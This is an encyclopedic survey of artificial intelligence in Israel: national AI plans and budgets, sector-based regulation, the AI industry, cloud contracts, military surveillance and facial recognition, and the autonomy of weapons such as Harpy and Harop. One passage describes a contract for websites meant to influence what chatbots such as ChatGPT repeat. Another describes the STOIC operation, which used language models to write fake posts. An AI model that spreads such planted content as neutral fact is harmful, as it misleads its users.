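# Artificial intelligence in Israel: government policy, industry and military use since 2019

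## Government plans, regulation and the exclusion of military AI

Israel has a large technology industry, and its army uses artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and intelligence work. Since 2018, Israeli governments have tried to direct civilian AI through national plans, most of which they have only partly carried out.

Several public bodies share the work on civilian AI. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology holds the government's mandate to lead AI policy. The Israel Innovation Authority, a public agency, funds research and development in industry and has drafted its own strategy for the sector, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026). Both belong to TELEM, a voluntary forum of research-funding bodies, along with the Finance Ministry, the committee that plans and budgets higher education, and the Defense Ministry's research directorate.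 TELEM ran the national AI program until the Prime Minister's Office set up a rival body, the National AI Directorate, which has led civilian AI policy since October 2025 under the retired brigadier general Erez Askal.

The Defense Ministry develops and buys equipment for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and in 2025 it opened an administration for AI and autonomy. Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, intercepts and analyses communications, and many founders of Israeli technology companies trained there.

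Public debate often conflates two forms of military AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that searches for a radar and dives on it. A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, such as proposing a building as a target, but a person formally decides. Even if an officer approves every proposal within seconds, the software still counts as decision support, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

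### Four national plans and what became of the money

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu commissioned the first plan in 2018 from Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired general and professor, and Eviatar Matania, who had earlier written the country's cybersecurity plan together. Hundreds of volunteer experts worked on it, and they proposed spending 10 billion shekels (about $3 billion at the September 2025 exchange rate). Ministries received the final report in September 2020, but no government ever debated it. Globes, in *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, a critical survey from August 2026, attributes this to repeated elections and political upheaval. The State Comptroller of Israel, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of national preparedness, faults the head of the National Security Council for not bringing the report before the government once the experts had finished.

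A committee led by Orna Berry, a former chief scientist and Google Israel executive, wrote the second plan for the TELEM Forum. The plan came out in December 2020 with a proposed budget of NIS 5 billion. The government adopted it in two stages, with about NIS 550 million in August 2021 for the years to 2023 and up to NIS 500 million more in February 2023. The total of roughly NIS 1 billion was a fifth of the proposed budget.

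When the first phase ended at the close of 2023, signed agreements covered only 40% of its approved budget, according to the State Comptroller. The participating bodies had not yet carried out tens of millions of shekels' worth of those agreements.

| First phase, 2021–2023 | Approved (NIS million) | Under contract by end of 2023 (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
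| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Training and recruiting people | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Whole phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

The share for the language line overstates its progress because it includes a NIS 37 million contract that the Defense Ministry's research directorate signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. Without that contract, the share drops to 56%. The same directorate had committed to setting up computing infrastructure for training large models but had not done so. Universities got about 50 scholarships, although Berry's committee had recommended around 1,000, and NIS 44 million for new faculty and research grants went unused.

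The NIS 500 million second phase started late as well. The TELEM members signed their agreement in September 2024, a year and a half after the government's decision, and moved the end date from 2026 to 2027. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced a national research institute, AI tools for public services and wider access to state data. Although the program is called civilian, the Authority also announced a training program inside the IDF to produce hundreds of AI specialists, and research projects with applications in defence.

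The State Comptroller found that the root problem was that nobody was in charge. The TELEM Forum worked by voluntary agreement and had no budgetary authority. The Ministry of Innovation, which had a mandate, wrote a national program in 2022 (not included in Globes' count of four) but stopped pursuing it after the government changed at the end of that year. The Comptroller also cites international rankings, in which Israel fell from 5th to 9th on the Tortoise index between 2019 and 2024 and from 20th to 30th on Oxford's index of government readiness between 2020 and 2023. The Tortoise drop is weak evidence because the index grew from 62 countries to 83 over that period. Its component scores are more useful. In 2024, Israel did well on human capital and research but ranked 32nd for government strategy and 65th for operating environment.

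The third and largest plan came in 2025, when Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general and professor, proposed spending NIS 25 billion over five years. Of this, NIS 18 billion would go to setting up a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia processors within two years, NIS 2 billion to bringing researchers home and training new ones, and NIS 1 billion to teaching AI in high schools and the IDF. Nagel also wanted a Hebrew language model and a directorate to run the effort.

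The directorate is the part that the government adopted quickly. When it created the body in September 2025, it promised a multi-year national plan within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*. That put the deadline in January 2026. Ministers approved a preliminary work plan on 17 May, as JNS reported in *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*, and the full program on 16 June. According to Israel National News's summary, the resolution covers computing infrastructure, a quantum computer, workforce training, a national AI institute and better public services, with special attention to cybersecurity, robotics and deepfakes.

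Askal presented the details in August, during an election campaign. Pupils in the eighth and ninth grades would have 30 hours of AI lessons a year. The Directorate would bring 100 scientists back to Israel, of whom three had agreed so far. It would also invite bids for a quantum computer, but named no budget. The Innovation Authority had already issued its own call for a quantum computer, with NIS 100 million for 2026. Globes quoted an unnamed industry figure who called the package "too little and too late", and reported that the Finance Ministry's Budget Department found it bombastic and unconvincing.

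There is a case for modest plans, because the Directorate began with 20 posts and has to persuade the ministries of education, health and transport to change how they work. In June 2026 the Jerusalem Post described it as a coordinator and a "plumber" who clears red tape for private investors, a role that requires less public money than Nagel's design. Askal, who runs the programs, said at the launch that some already had "real results", according to Israel National News, but the Directorate had then existed for less than a year.

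### Sovereign AI, counted in processors

Askal defends the program as a way to protect Israel's sovereignty. Askal told a conference at Tel Aviv University in November 2026 that within five to seven years, countries without a plan will lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies, because AI will be running electricity, water and health care. The Jerusalem Post's report, *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, adds that Askal would still use foreign suppliers but wants to keep control of the AI inside critical infrastructure. In the same lecture, Askal gave targets of 2 gigawatts of electricity, 100,000 graphics processors, an Israeli quantum computer and a sovereign foundation model (a large general-purpose model under Israeli control), according to i24NEWS in *Israel's AI chief* (2026).

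The goal of 100,000 processors is 25 times the estimated 4,000 in Israel's one civilian national supercomputer. Its operators lease those processors from Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. Globes also reports that the state's NIS 160 million paid for about 1,000 processors, but does not explain the difference between the two figures. At $135,000 for each of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, 100,000 would cost $13.5 billion, or about NIS 45 billion at the September 2025 exchange rate. That is well above the total for Nagel's five-year plan. The Directorate's reported 2026 budget of NIS 3 billion would buy about 6,600 processors and leave nothing for buildings, power or staff.

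Officials seem to know this. Globes reported that people in the Finance Ministry and the Directorate would settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more processors for government and universities, while encouraging private data-centre companies to buy tens of thousands, perhaps 60,000, for industry. Even the highest figures, together with the processors in the existing machine, add up to 70,000, of which the state would have direct use of about 10,000.

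In August the government was planning to put its new supercomputer in a foreign country because it could build there much faster. Critics objected that this makes a critical resource dependent on another state, an objection that is hard to answer on Askal's own premises. Israel may also lack control over the largest site proposed on its own soil. The Jerusalem Post reported that, under a joint initiative Israelis call Project Spire, Israel would lease land in the western Negev to the United States for a secure complex with servers, chip design and model training. So far, very little of the hardware meets the ambition for Israeli control that the word "sovereign" describes.

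In the summer of 2026 the Public Utilities Authority stopped approving electricity grid connections for data centres for a four-month review, which froze dozens of projects. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, decided against entering the market, and shares in the Israeli developer Mega Or fell 22% in a month. The Directorate said it was working on new approval criteria, including proof of finance, and was confident of securing 2 gigawatts. Industry critics replied that it should have anticipated the problem. The review will end by mid-December 2026 unless the Authority extends it.

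The government has been undecided about the language model for even longer. Berry's committee recommended one in 2020. According to Globes, the state shelved the project after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, having already spent millions of shekels. This conflicts with the Comptroller's account, in which the NIS 37 million contract of December 2023 was for such a model, in Hebrew and Arabic, with an international company as partner and a first version due by mid-2025. Globes may be referring to an earlier attempt. In August 2026 the Directorate was inviting proposals for an Israeli model and had not decided whether Israeli or foreign companies would build it. The worry behind the project is that a foreign supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or its government, could one day cut off Israeli institutions. But there are few Israeli candidates to build it, since AI21 has run into trouble and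 Anthropic was moving towards buying Decart.

### The Directorate's budget and the 2026 election

Sources give two very different figures for the Directorate's budget. The smaller, NIS 120 million, comes from the decision that created the Directorate. Xinhua, citing a Finance Ministry statement, reported it as the budget for 2025 and 2026 in *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). It covers setting up the office and its 20 posts. From 2027, it is replaced by NIS 13 million a year for salaries and running costs.

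The NIS 3 billion is Globes' figure for the Directorate's total budget in 2026, including program spending. The Directorate had expected NIS 2.5 billion for processors, on top of NIS 1.1 billion that the state had first approved for the higher-education budgeting committee and then moved into the Directorate's accounts. The Finance Ministry merged the two sums and allowed an increase of only NIS 1 billion. Globes does not reconcile these numbers with its total, and Askal's presentation had no breakdown. If the NIS 3 billion includes the NIS 1.1 billion, more than a third of the total is money that had already been approved for the committee.

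Because the budget was so large, the way Askal was appointed became contentious. Government officials complained to CTech that the appointment was abrupt and made without a competitive tender. Ziv Katzir, the director of the older program, and Yoav Shoham, its scientific adviser, resigned. The TELEM Forum still exists, and the Budget Department has complained that both the forum and the Directorate are responsible for buying processors.

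The Directorate was also close to Netanyahu's campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu promises high-tech entrepreneur Dobronsky AI minister role* reported that Oren Dobronsky, a candidate of Netanyahu's Likud party, would take charge of AI in the next government. The election of 27 October 2026 disrupted that plan. ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026) gives the final count for the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Netanyahu's bloc won 53, the main opposition under Gadi Eisenkot, a former IDF chief of staff, won 48, and Arab-led parties won 19. On 6 December Eisenkot told the president that he had formed a government, but it must still win a confidence vote, according to Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov't* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026) reports that Eisenkot has promised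 new elections if the coalition cannot broaden.

This makes the Directorate's future uncertain, but does not necessarily mean it will be abolished. Askal was still in charge in November and used the Tel Aviv lecture to launch the national AI institute. But the Directorate belongs to the prime minister, and the one who backed it is leaving office. Walla reported that Eisenkot pledged during the campaign to cut the number of ministries from 37 to 24. The Directorate is not a ministry, but a smaller government might well return its work to the Innovation Authority. It could also keep the Directorate, which already has staff, premises and a cabinet resolution behind it.

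### Regulation by sector

None of the eight provisions in Israel National News's summary of the June resolution regulates what AI may or may not do. Israel's approach to regulation was set out in December 2023, when the ministries of innovation and justice published a policy on AI regulation and ethics. They decided against a general AI law and left each regulator to deal with AI in its own field, with the banking supervisor responsible for credit scoring and the Health Ministry for diagnostic software. They preferred "soft" instruments, such as guidance, voluntary standards and supervised trials, and a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do. The policy lists concerns including discrimination, human oversight, explainability, safety and privacy, and proposes a centre to coordinate the regulators. It covers AI in the private sector, not the army.

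There are reasonable arguments for relying on existing regulators and laws instead of a new AI statute. A banking supervisor understands lending better than a new AI agency would, and can change a guideline in months, whereas changing a statute takes years. Much existing law already applies to AI; for example, discrimination law covers employers who discriminate using software. Israeli companies also sell mostly abroad, where they must follow foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act. An Israeli statute with different requirements would add to their costs without giving them access to new markets.

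But guidance is not binding, and some systems, such as general-purpose chatbots, have no obvious regulator. Coordination has also been poor. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* (2025) described the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Cyber Directorate and the Ministry of Justice drafting separate and sometimes contradictory rules. In 2024, the State Comptroller found that the government had still not approved the policy's principles, which left important elements without a legal basis. The Comptroller recommended updating the principles, bringing them to the government, and then considering either legislation on the EU model or sector rules like those in Britain and Australia.

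The job now overlaps with Askal's. When the Prime Minister's Office announced the appointment, it listed regulation among the Directorate's tasks, The Jerusalem Post reported. *Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that in June 2026 Askal told an audience at the Israeli embassy in Washington that Israel intended to invest in AI ethics. Such investment would not by itself create binding rules. The foundation, a think tank where Nagel is a senior fellow, favours closer cooperation.

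The binding rules that apply to AI are mostly older, general laws. The most important is the Protection of Privacy Law of 1981, which the Knesset amended in August 2024 with effect from August 2025. The amendment widened the definition of personal information, required many public bodies and large handlers of sensitive data to appoint a privacy officer, and gave the Privacy Protection Authority the power to impose substantial fines. The law covers companies that train models on Israelis' personal records, but it does not classify AI systems by risk or require models to be tested before release.

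Section 19 exempts security authorities from liability under the law for infringements they reasonably commit in the course of their duties. These authorities include the police, the domestic and foreign intelligence agencies, and the IDF's intelligence branch, to which Unit 8200 belongs.

### The Council of Europe convention and national defence

Israel's one international commitment on AI regulation has a similar but wider gap. On 5 September 2024, Israel signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Israel is not a member but took part in the negotiations.

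States that join the convention agree to keep AI systems consistent with human rights from design to retirement. They must provide for transparency, oversight, accountability, equality and privacy, assess risks and impacts, and give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's provisions or take other measures that serve the same purpose. A state could meet most of these duties through sector regulators, so the treaty puts no pressure on Israel to pass a general AI law.

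Israel's signature obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the detailed obligations bind it only after ratification. Israel had not ratified the treaty as of mid-2025.

Ratification would change little for military AI. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must still conduct them consistently with international law, including human rights obligations, and with respect for its democratic institutions. Those conditions would cover an AI system that the domestic security service uses to watch suspects, but not one that the IDF uses to choose targets in a war, which is a matter of defence.

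The law of armed conflict still applies to such a system despite the exclusion, and binds Israel regardless of which AI agreements the country signs. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Israel has argued that existing law is enough.

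## AI companies and what they supply to the army and the state

Israeli companies have done better at building the equipment AI runs on than at building AI models. Training a large model takes thousands of processors, which exchange results after every step and sit idle while they wait for data. Mellanox, from Yokneam in northern Israel, made the network cards and switches that carry this traffic. Habana Labs designed processors for training. Run:ai wrote software that manages a shared pool of processors, so that one team can use chips another leaves idle. Hailo's chips run trained models inside devices such as security cameras and cars, without a data centre. American companies have bought, or agreed to buy, all four.

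| Company | Buyer | Price | Agreed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | Nvidia | $6.9 billion | March 2019 | Grew into a large part of Nvidia's business |
| Habana Labs | Intel | $2 billion | December 2019 | Intel absorbed it; most of its engineers left |
| Run:ai | Nvidia | $700 million (reported) | April 2024 | Nvidia closed the deal in December 2024 |
| Hailo | Microchip | Undisclosed | July 2026 | Most staff expected to join Microchip |

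Nvidia outbid Intel for Mellanox, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Buys Israeli AI Startup Habana Labs for $2 Billion*. Nine months later, Intel announced that it was buying Habana to strengthen its AI products, according to Israel Hayom's *Intel buys Israel's Habana Labs for $2B* (2019).

Nvidia bought Mellanox and Intel bought Habana at around the same time, but Mellanox has done better. It now brings in more than $13 billion a year and employs thousands of people in Israel, the business daily Calcalist reported. Habana started well, and Amazon rated its Gaudi processor 40% more efficient than Nvidia's equivalent. But the third Gaudi missed Intel's revenue targets, and Intel decided not to market its successor. According to Calcalist, Habana lost almost all of its founders, managers and engineers within the four years covered by their retention terms. The paper's sources all blamed Intel's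 management. They are probably partly right, but Habana also had a harder task, because Gaudi had to win customers away from Nvidia's processors, while Mellanox's links made those processors more useful.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai took eight months because the European Commission first examined whether Nvidia might make its processors work less well with software that competes with Run:ai's. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions. In 2025 Nvidia released Run:ai's scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, as open source.

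The AI chipmaker Hailo raised more than $350 million and was once valued at more than $1 billion. In June 2026 it laid off half its workforce, and a shareholder, Delek Automotive Systems, said it would write off most of its NIS 197 million stake, according to Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* (2026). The next month Microchip, an Arizona chipmaker, agreed to buy the company. Microchip (2026) expected the deal to close by the end of September and to have no material effect on its results. Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026) reported that Hailo had dozens of customers, mostly in East Asia and especially China, but never earned much from them.

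### AI21 and Decart

AI21 Labs was Israel's main attempt to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic in language models. Amnon Shashua, founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started it in 2017 with Ori Goshen and Yoav Shoham, the scientist who later advised the national AI program. It raised $636 million, according to Meir Orbach's *After Layoffs of More Than 60% of Employees* (2026). In May 2026 it laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped developing its Jamba models. Its only remaining active product was Maestro, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Shashua left the company in July.

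Accounts differ on whether AI21 effectively sold itself. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cited sources saying Nebius, the company behind the national supercomputer's processors, was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team. AI21 confirmed it had discussed a sale or an investment but said the talks ended in a commercial agreement to offer Maestro on Nebius's cloud.

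AI21's record of denials is a reason for caution. The company said in a statement quoted in Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* that it had not discussed an acquisition with Nvidia. Yet Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* described advanced talks at a valuation of $2 billion to $3 billion. AI21 itself said a funding round, reportedly from Google and Nvidia, was delayed because investment talks had turned into acquisition talks. The company has survived, and in November 2026 Shoham and Goshen, who were still in charge, told Globes about a new product that has Nvidia's support.

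Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada set out to do much the same thing as AI21 and have done far better, so Israel's size alone does not seem to explain AI21's failure. Calcalist reported annualised revenue of about $400 million for Mistral and $200 million for Cohere, while industry estimates put AI21's below $50 million a year for several years. AI21 had also spread itself over several lines of business, including a consumer writing assistant that it dropped in 2025.

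Decart, which Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev founded in 2023, earns its revenue mainly from software that makes other companies' models run more efficiently on graphics processors. It also builds its own models. Lucy edits video in real time, and Oasis generates simulated environments for training robots. Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* (2026) reported that Decart's models had struggled to bring in steady revenue, and named Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, among the company's investors. A funding round in May 2026 valued Decart at about $4 billion.

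That August, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was about to buy Decart, and some newspapers treated the sale as settled. Anthropic withdrew in September from the purchase, worth about $6 billion, according to Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Decart's owners had already turned down a higher offer from Nvidia because they preferred to be paid in Anthropic shares before that company went public. Anthropic and Decart had signed only a letter of intent, so Anthropic owed nothing for withdrawing.

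There are two explanations for the collapse of Anthropic's $6 billion deal to buy Decart. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic lost interest after inspecting the business, perhaps because it thought it could build similar technology itself. According to Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026), people close to Decart said that Anthropic wanted to move the centre of operations to San Francisco and the founders refused. As the rejected company, Decart has an obvious reason to prefer the second explanation. But if it is true, it changes what Israel lost. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart* described the sale as a missed chance for Anthropic's first development centre in Israel, whereas the plan Globes described would have moved Decart's roughly 100 Israeli employees to California.

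### Foreign buyers and the case against scale

The wider industry is healthy by the usual measures. The Israel Innovation Authority puts high-tech at about 17% of GDP, more than half of exports and 11.5% of the workforce. Startups raised $15.6 billion in 2025, up 24% from 2024, and mergers and acquisitions totaled $82 billion, including Google's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Israel climbed back from ninth to seventh on the Tortoise index in 2025, and from 32nd to 14th on the index's government strategy component.

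The Authority's April 2026 draft strategy nonetheless advises Israel not to compete with the United States and China on scale. The five largest American technology companies expected to invest $660 billion to $690 billion in 2026. The Authority argues that the leading models are converging and getting cheaper, so more of the profit will go to companies that apply them. It notes that the gap between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. It wants Israel to concentrate on applications, on the equipment and software behind AI, on "physical AI" such as robotics, and on a place in American-led supply alliances. This advice is hard to reconcile with the Directorate's plans for a sovereign model and 100,000 processors, although the Authority also wants affordable computing for Israeli companies.

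AI21's decline supports the advice about large models. Hailo had a specialism and hundreds of millions of dollars, but still could not sell enough chips. This weakens the rest of the argument, because the Authority expects Israeli skill to outweigh size in specialised chips. Its five-year targets include ten new chip-design startups and 15 infrastructure companies with annual revenue of $50 million. In applications, the Authority warns that AI agents threaten Israel's enterprise-software companies, because agents may soon provide the products they sell at almost no cost.

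The columnist Niv Lilian (2026), in *AI*, is more pessimistic, arguing that the contest is between the United States and China and that Israel is not a contender. This is fair for the largest models, but it overlooks Mellanox.

Foreign purchases can strengthen the sector or drain it, depending largely on the buyer. Nvidia plans a 180,000-square-metre campus in Israel for about 10,000 employees, twice its present Israeli workforce. Intel, by contrast, has cut its Israeli workforce from a peak of 12,000, according to Ynetnews' *Intel slashes jobs in Israel as Nvidia expands*. Small purchases can also keep teams together. When the American startup Unconventional AI bought the chip company NeuReality in October 2026, the founder and 40 employees in Israel joined the buyer, according to Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* (2026).

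Selling a company also helps fund new ones. Avigdor Willenz, Habana's chairman, had earlier sold one chip company to Marvell and another, Annapurna Labs, to Amazon, where it developed the Trainium AI processor. The drain is therefore hard to see in jobs or new ventures, at least when the buyer is growing. It is easier to see in the loss of control, since Intel decided what happened to Habana's chips and nobody in Israel could overrule it.

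### Project Nimbus

The state also relies on foreign companies for computing. Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that the Finance Ministry awarded in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to ministries and other public bodies, including the defence establishment. They had to build data centres in Israel so that government data stays in the country and under Israeli law. The services include storage, computing power and ready-made AI tools, such as those that recognise objects in images.

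The contract places unusual restrictions on the companies. When the state signed it, Finance Ministry officials said that it barred the suppliers from cutting off service under boycott pressure or refusing to serve particular government bodies. In October 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported from leaked documents that the ban applies even if a customer breaks the company's terms of service.

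The same investigation described a secret warning system. If a foreign court orders a supplier to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the supplier must pay the Israeli government a sum based on that country's dialling code. The supplier would pay 1,000 shekels for an American order (+1) and 3,900 for an Italian one (+39). Google and Amazon denied that they evade legal obligations, and the Finance Ministry denied that Israel makes companies break the law.

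Google has long said that Nimbus serves ordinary ministries, which must follow Google's usage rules, and is not aimed at classified or military work involving weapons or intelligence. Time magazine reported in 2024, citing a company document, that the Defense Ministry had its own entry point to Google's cloud. In February 2026 The Washington Post reported on a former employee's complaint to the American securities regulator. The complaint alleged that in 2024 Google staff had helped an Israeli military contractor use the Gemini model to find objects such as vehicles and soldiers in drone footage. Google replied that it had answered a routine support question from an account that spent too little on AI for any meaningful use. If correct, the allegation would show that Google staff helped with one request, but not that a weapons program ran on Google's cloud.

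### Unit 8200 and Microsoft Azure

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but sold cloud services to the army under separate agreements. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been using a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence agencies have long intercepted the calls of chosen suspects, but the cloud gave Unit 8200 enough space to keep almost everyone's calls and search them later. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes and to find grounds for arrests.

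Microsoft replied that it had not known what the unit was storing. In May, after an earlier review, it had announced that it had found no evidence that the army used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It now hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions belonging to one unit of the Defense Ministry but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Smith said that the investigators had examined Microsoft's business records, not the customer's content, so the review did not test the claim about air strikes.

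The IDF had said in August that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's findings unless the army meant that Microsoft only rented it the storage space. After the shutdown, an Israeli security official said it would not harm the army's capabilities. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, within days of the first article, and that sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. If the reported terms of the Nimbus contract are accurate, they would prevent Amazon and Google from shutting off services under it as Microsoft did.

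### Facial recognition in the West Bank and Gaza

The army also uses AI to identify Palestinians by their faces. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that soldiers in the West Bank photographed Palestinians, including children, with a phone app called Blue Wolf, and that commanders offered prizes to the units that took the most pictures. Software converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and stores it with the person's details.

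At a checkpoint, a camera photographs a person's face, and the software compares its template with the stored ones. It reports a match if the similarity passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more of the wrong ones. When few of the people scanned are wanted, a large share of even a good system's alarms can be false. If a system wrongly flags one person in 1,000, and 10,000 people pass in a day, ten of them wanted, it will raise about ten false alarms. Even if it also finds all ten wanted people, about half of its alarms will be false.

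Amnesty International, in *Automated Apartheid* (2023), described the army's use of Red Wolf, a facial recognition system, at checkpoints in Hebron, where some Palestinians have to pass a checkpoint to reach their homes. The soldier's screen shows a colour that indicates whether to let the person through, stop them or detain them. If the system does not recognise a face, the soldier can link it to the person's identity card so that the system recognises it in future. People can therefore be added to the database without being asked when they walk through. Amnesty also reported that soldiers could refuse passage to someone who was not in the database. Its account relies largely on residents and on soldiers who spoke to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group critical of the occupation.

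In Gaza the army used software from Corsight, a Tel Aviv company that says its technology can identify people from partly hidden faces. Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times reported in March 2024 that intelligence officers first used the program to look for hostages and later for people suspected of ties to Hamas. Cameras scanned Palestinians as they fled south along Gaza's main road. Officers said that the software worked poorly on grainy footage and sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Some also used Google Photos, a consumer service, which they found better at matching partly covered faces.

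The poet Mosab Abu Toha was one of those stopped. Soldiers pulled him out of a crowd in November 2023 while his family was trying to leave Gaza. Israeli intelligence officials told Frenkel that the cameras had identified him and that a program had then found his name on a list of wanted people. Abu Toha said he was beaten and interrogated over two days, after which soldiers called his detention a mistake. On the officials' account, the software recognised the right man but the list was wrong, so a more accurate camera would not have prevented the detention, although the case is often cited as a false match.

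The IDF says such operations in the West Bank are part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve life for Palestinians there, presumably through quicker crossings. On Gaza, it told The New York Times that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit harm to uninvolved people, but it would not discuss its capabilities. Corsight declined to comment.

### STOIC and the Diaspora Ministry

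Some AI work for the state was meant to influence public opinion abroad. In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta announced that they had removed accounts run by STOIC, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv. According to OpenAI, STOIC used its models to write articles and comments about the war in Gaza and to invent biographies for the fake users who posted them. The posts appeared on Facebook, Instagram, X and websites made to look like independent news outlets. They targeted readers in the United States, Canada and Israel, and some of the fake accounts posed as Jewish students or African Americans.

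Neither OpenAI nor Meta named a client. A week later, The New York Times, citing current and former officials and documents, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign in October 2023 and set aside about $2 million for it. One aim was to press American members of Congress, particularly Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military. The ministry denied involvement in the campaign and any connection to STOIC. Neither company has publicly confirmed the link to the ministry.

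The campaign used AI to write comments, but it reached few people. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts. About 500 accounts had followed the pages and about 2,000 had followed the Instagram accounts, though some of these followers may also have been fake. STOIC had spent roughly $1,200 on advertising. OpenAI placed the operation near the bottom of a six-point scale of influence because the posts had not spread among real users.

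In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a company owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its duration, registered in the United States as an agent working for Israel through the advertising group Havas. Its four-month, $6 million contract called for videos and other material for young Americans, as well as websites meant to influence how chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions. A chatbot may repeat what such sites contain if it finds them in a web search or was trained on them. Unlike the STOIC campaign, this one was public from the start, because American law requires agents of foreign governments to disclose their contracts.

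## How much autonomy Israeli weapons have

A few Israeli weapons act on sensor data themselves, unlike cloud storage and facial recognition, which give soldiers information to act on. Each weapon's autonomy depends on who or what selects the target, who starts the attack, and whether a person can still stop it. Most public information about this comes from manufacturers and the press, because the IDF discloses little about the settings its crews use.

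| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Who starts the attack | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Its radar seeker | A crew launches it, but it begins the dive itself | Not after launch, in the original model |
| Harop | An operator watching video, or its seeker in radar-homing mode | The operator, or the seeker in radar-homing mode | Yes, while the radio link works |
| Iron Dome | Software, within areas that commanders set | Accounts differ: the crew, or the system under supervision | Yes, for a few seconds |
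| Sentry Tech | A remote operator | The same operator | Yes, by not firing |
| Smart Shooter sight | The soldier | The soldier pulls the trigger; software times the shot | Yes, by releasing the trigger |
| Drone swarm, Gaza 2021 | Unclear; software helped to find targets | Apparently soldiers, often with other weapons | Unclear |

### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned company, developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Before launch, the crew loads a route, a search area and a library of radar signals. Types of radar differ in the frequency, length and spacing of their pulses. A receiver in the drone's nose measures these features, and software compares them with the library. When a signal matches, the drone turns towards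 its source and dives, steering to keep the radar straight ahead. If the radar goes silent, the drone can break off and resume circling.

Nobody chooses the individual radar that the Harpy attacks, and the crew may not know the radar exists, since much of the weapon's purpose is to find hidden ones. The original Harpy also had no radio link through which an operator could call it back. Of all the weapons Israel is known to have exported, the Harpy most closely fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. It fit that definition long before the recent advances in AI, because matching radar pulses against a library requires no machine learning.

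Few civilian objects emit pulses like those of an air-defence radar, so the seeker is unlikely to home in on a bus. But it cannot detect whether the radar is in a desert or beside a hospital. The crew has to judge the surroundings before launch, across the whole search area and for as long as the drone can stay up, which the manufacturer puts at nine hours for the newer Harpy NG.

The same company's Harop adds a camera and a two-way radio link. An operator watches the video, chooses a target and orders the dive. The operator can also call off the attack in its final stage and send the drone back up to circle. Trade publications also describe a mode in which the Harop homes in on radars by itself, as the Harpy does. Militaries have a strong reason to want such a mode, because an enemy can jam a radio link.

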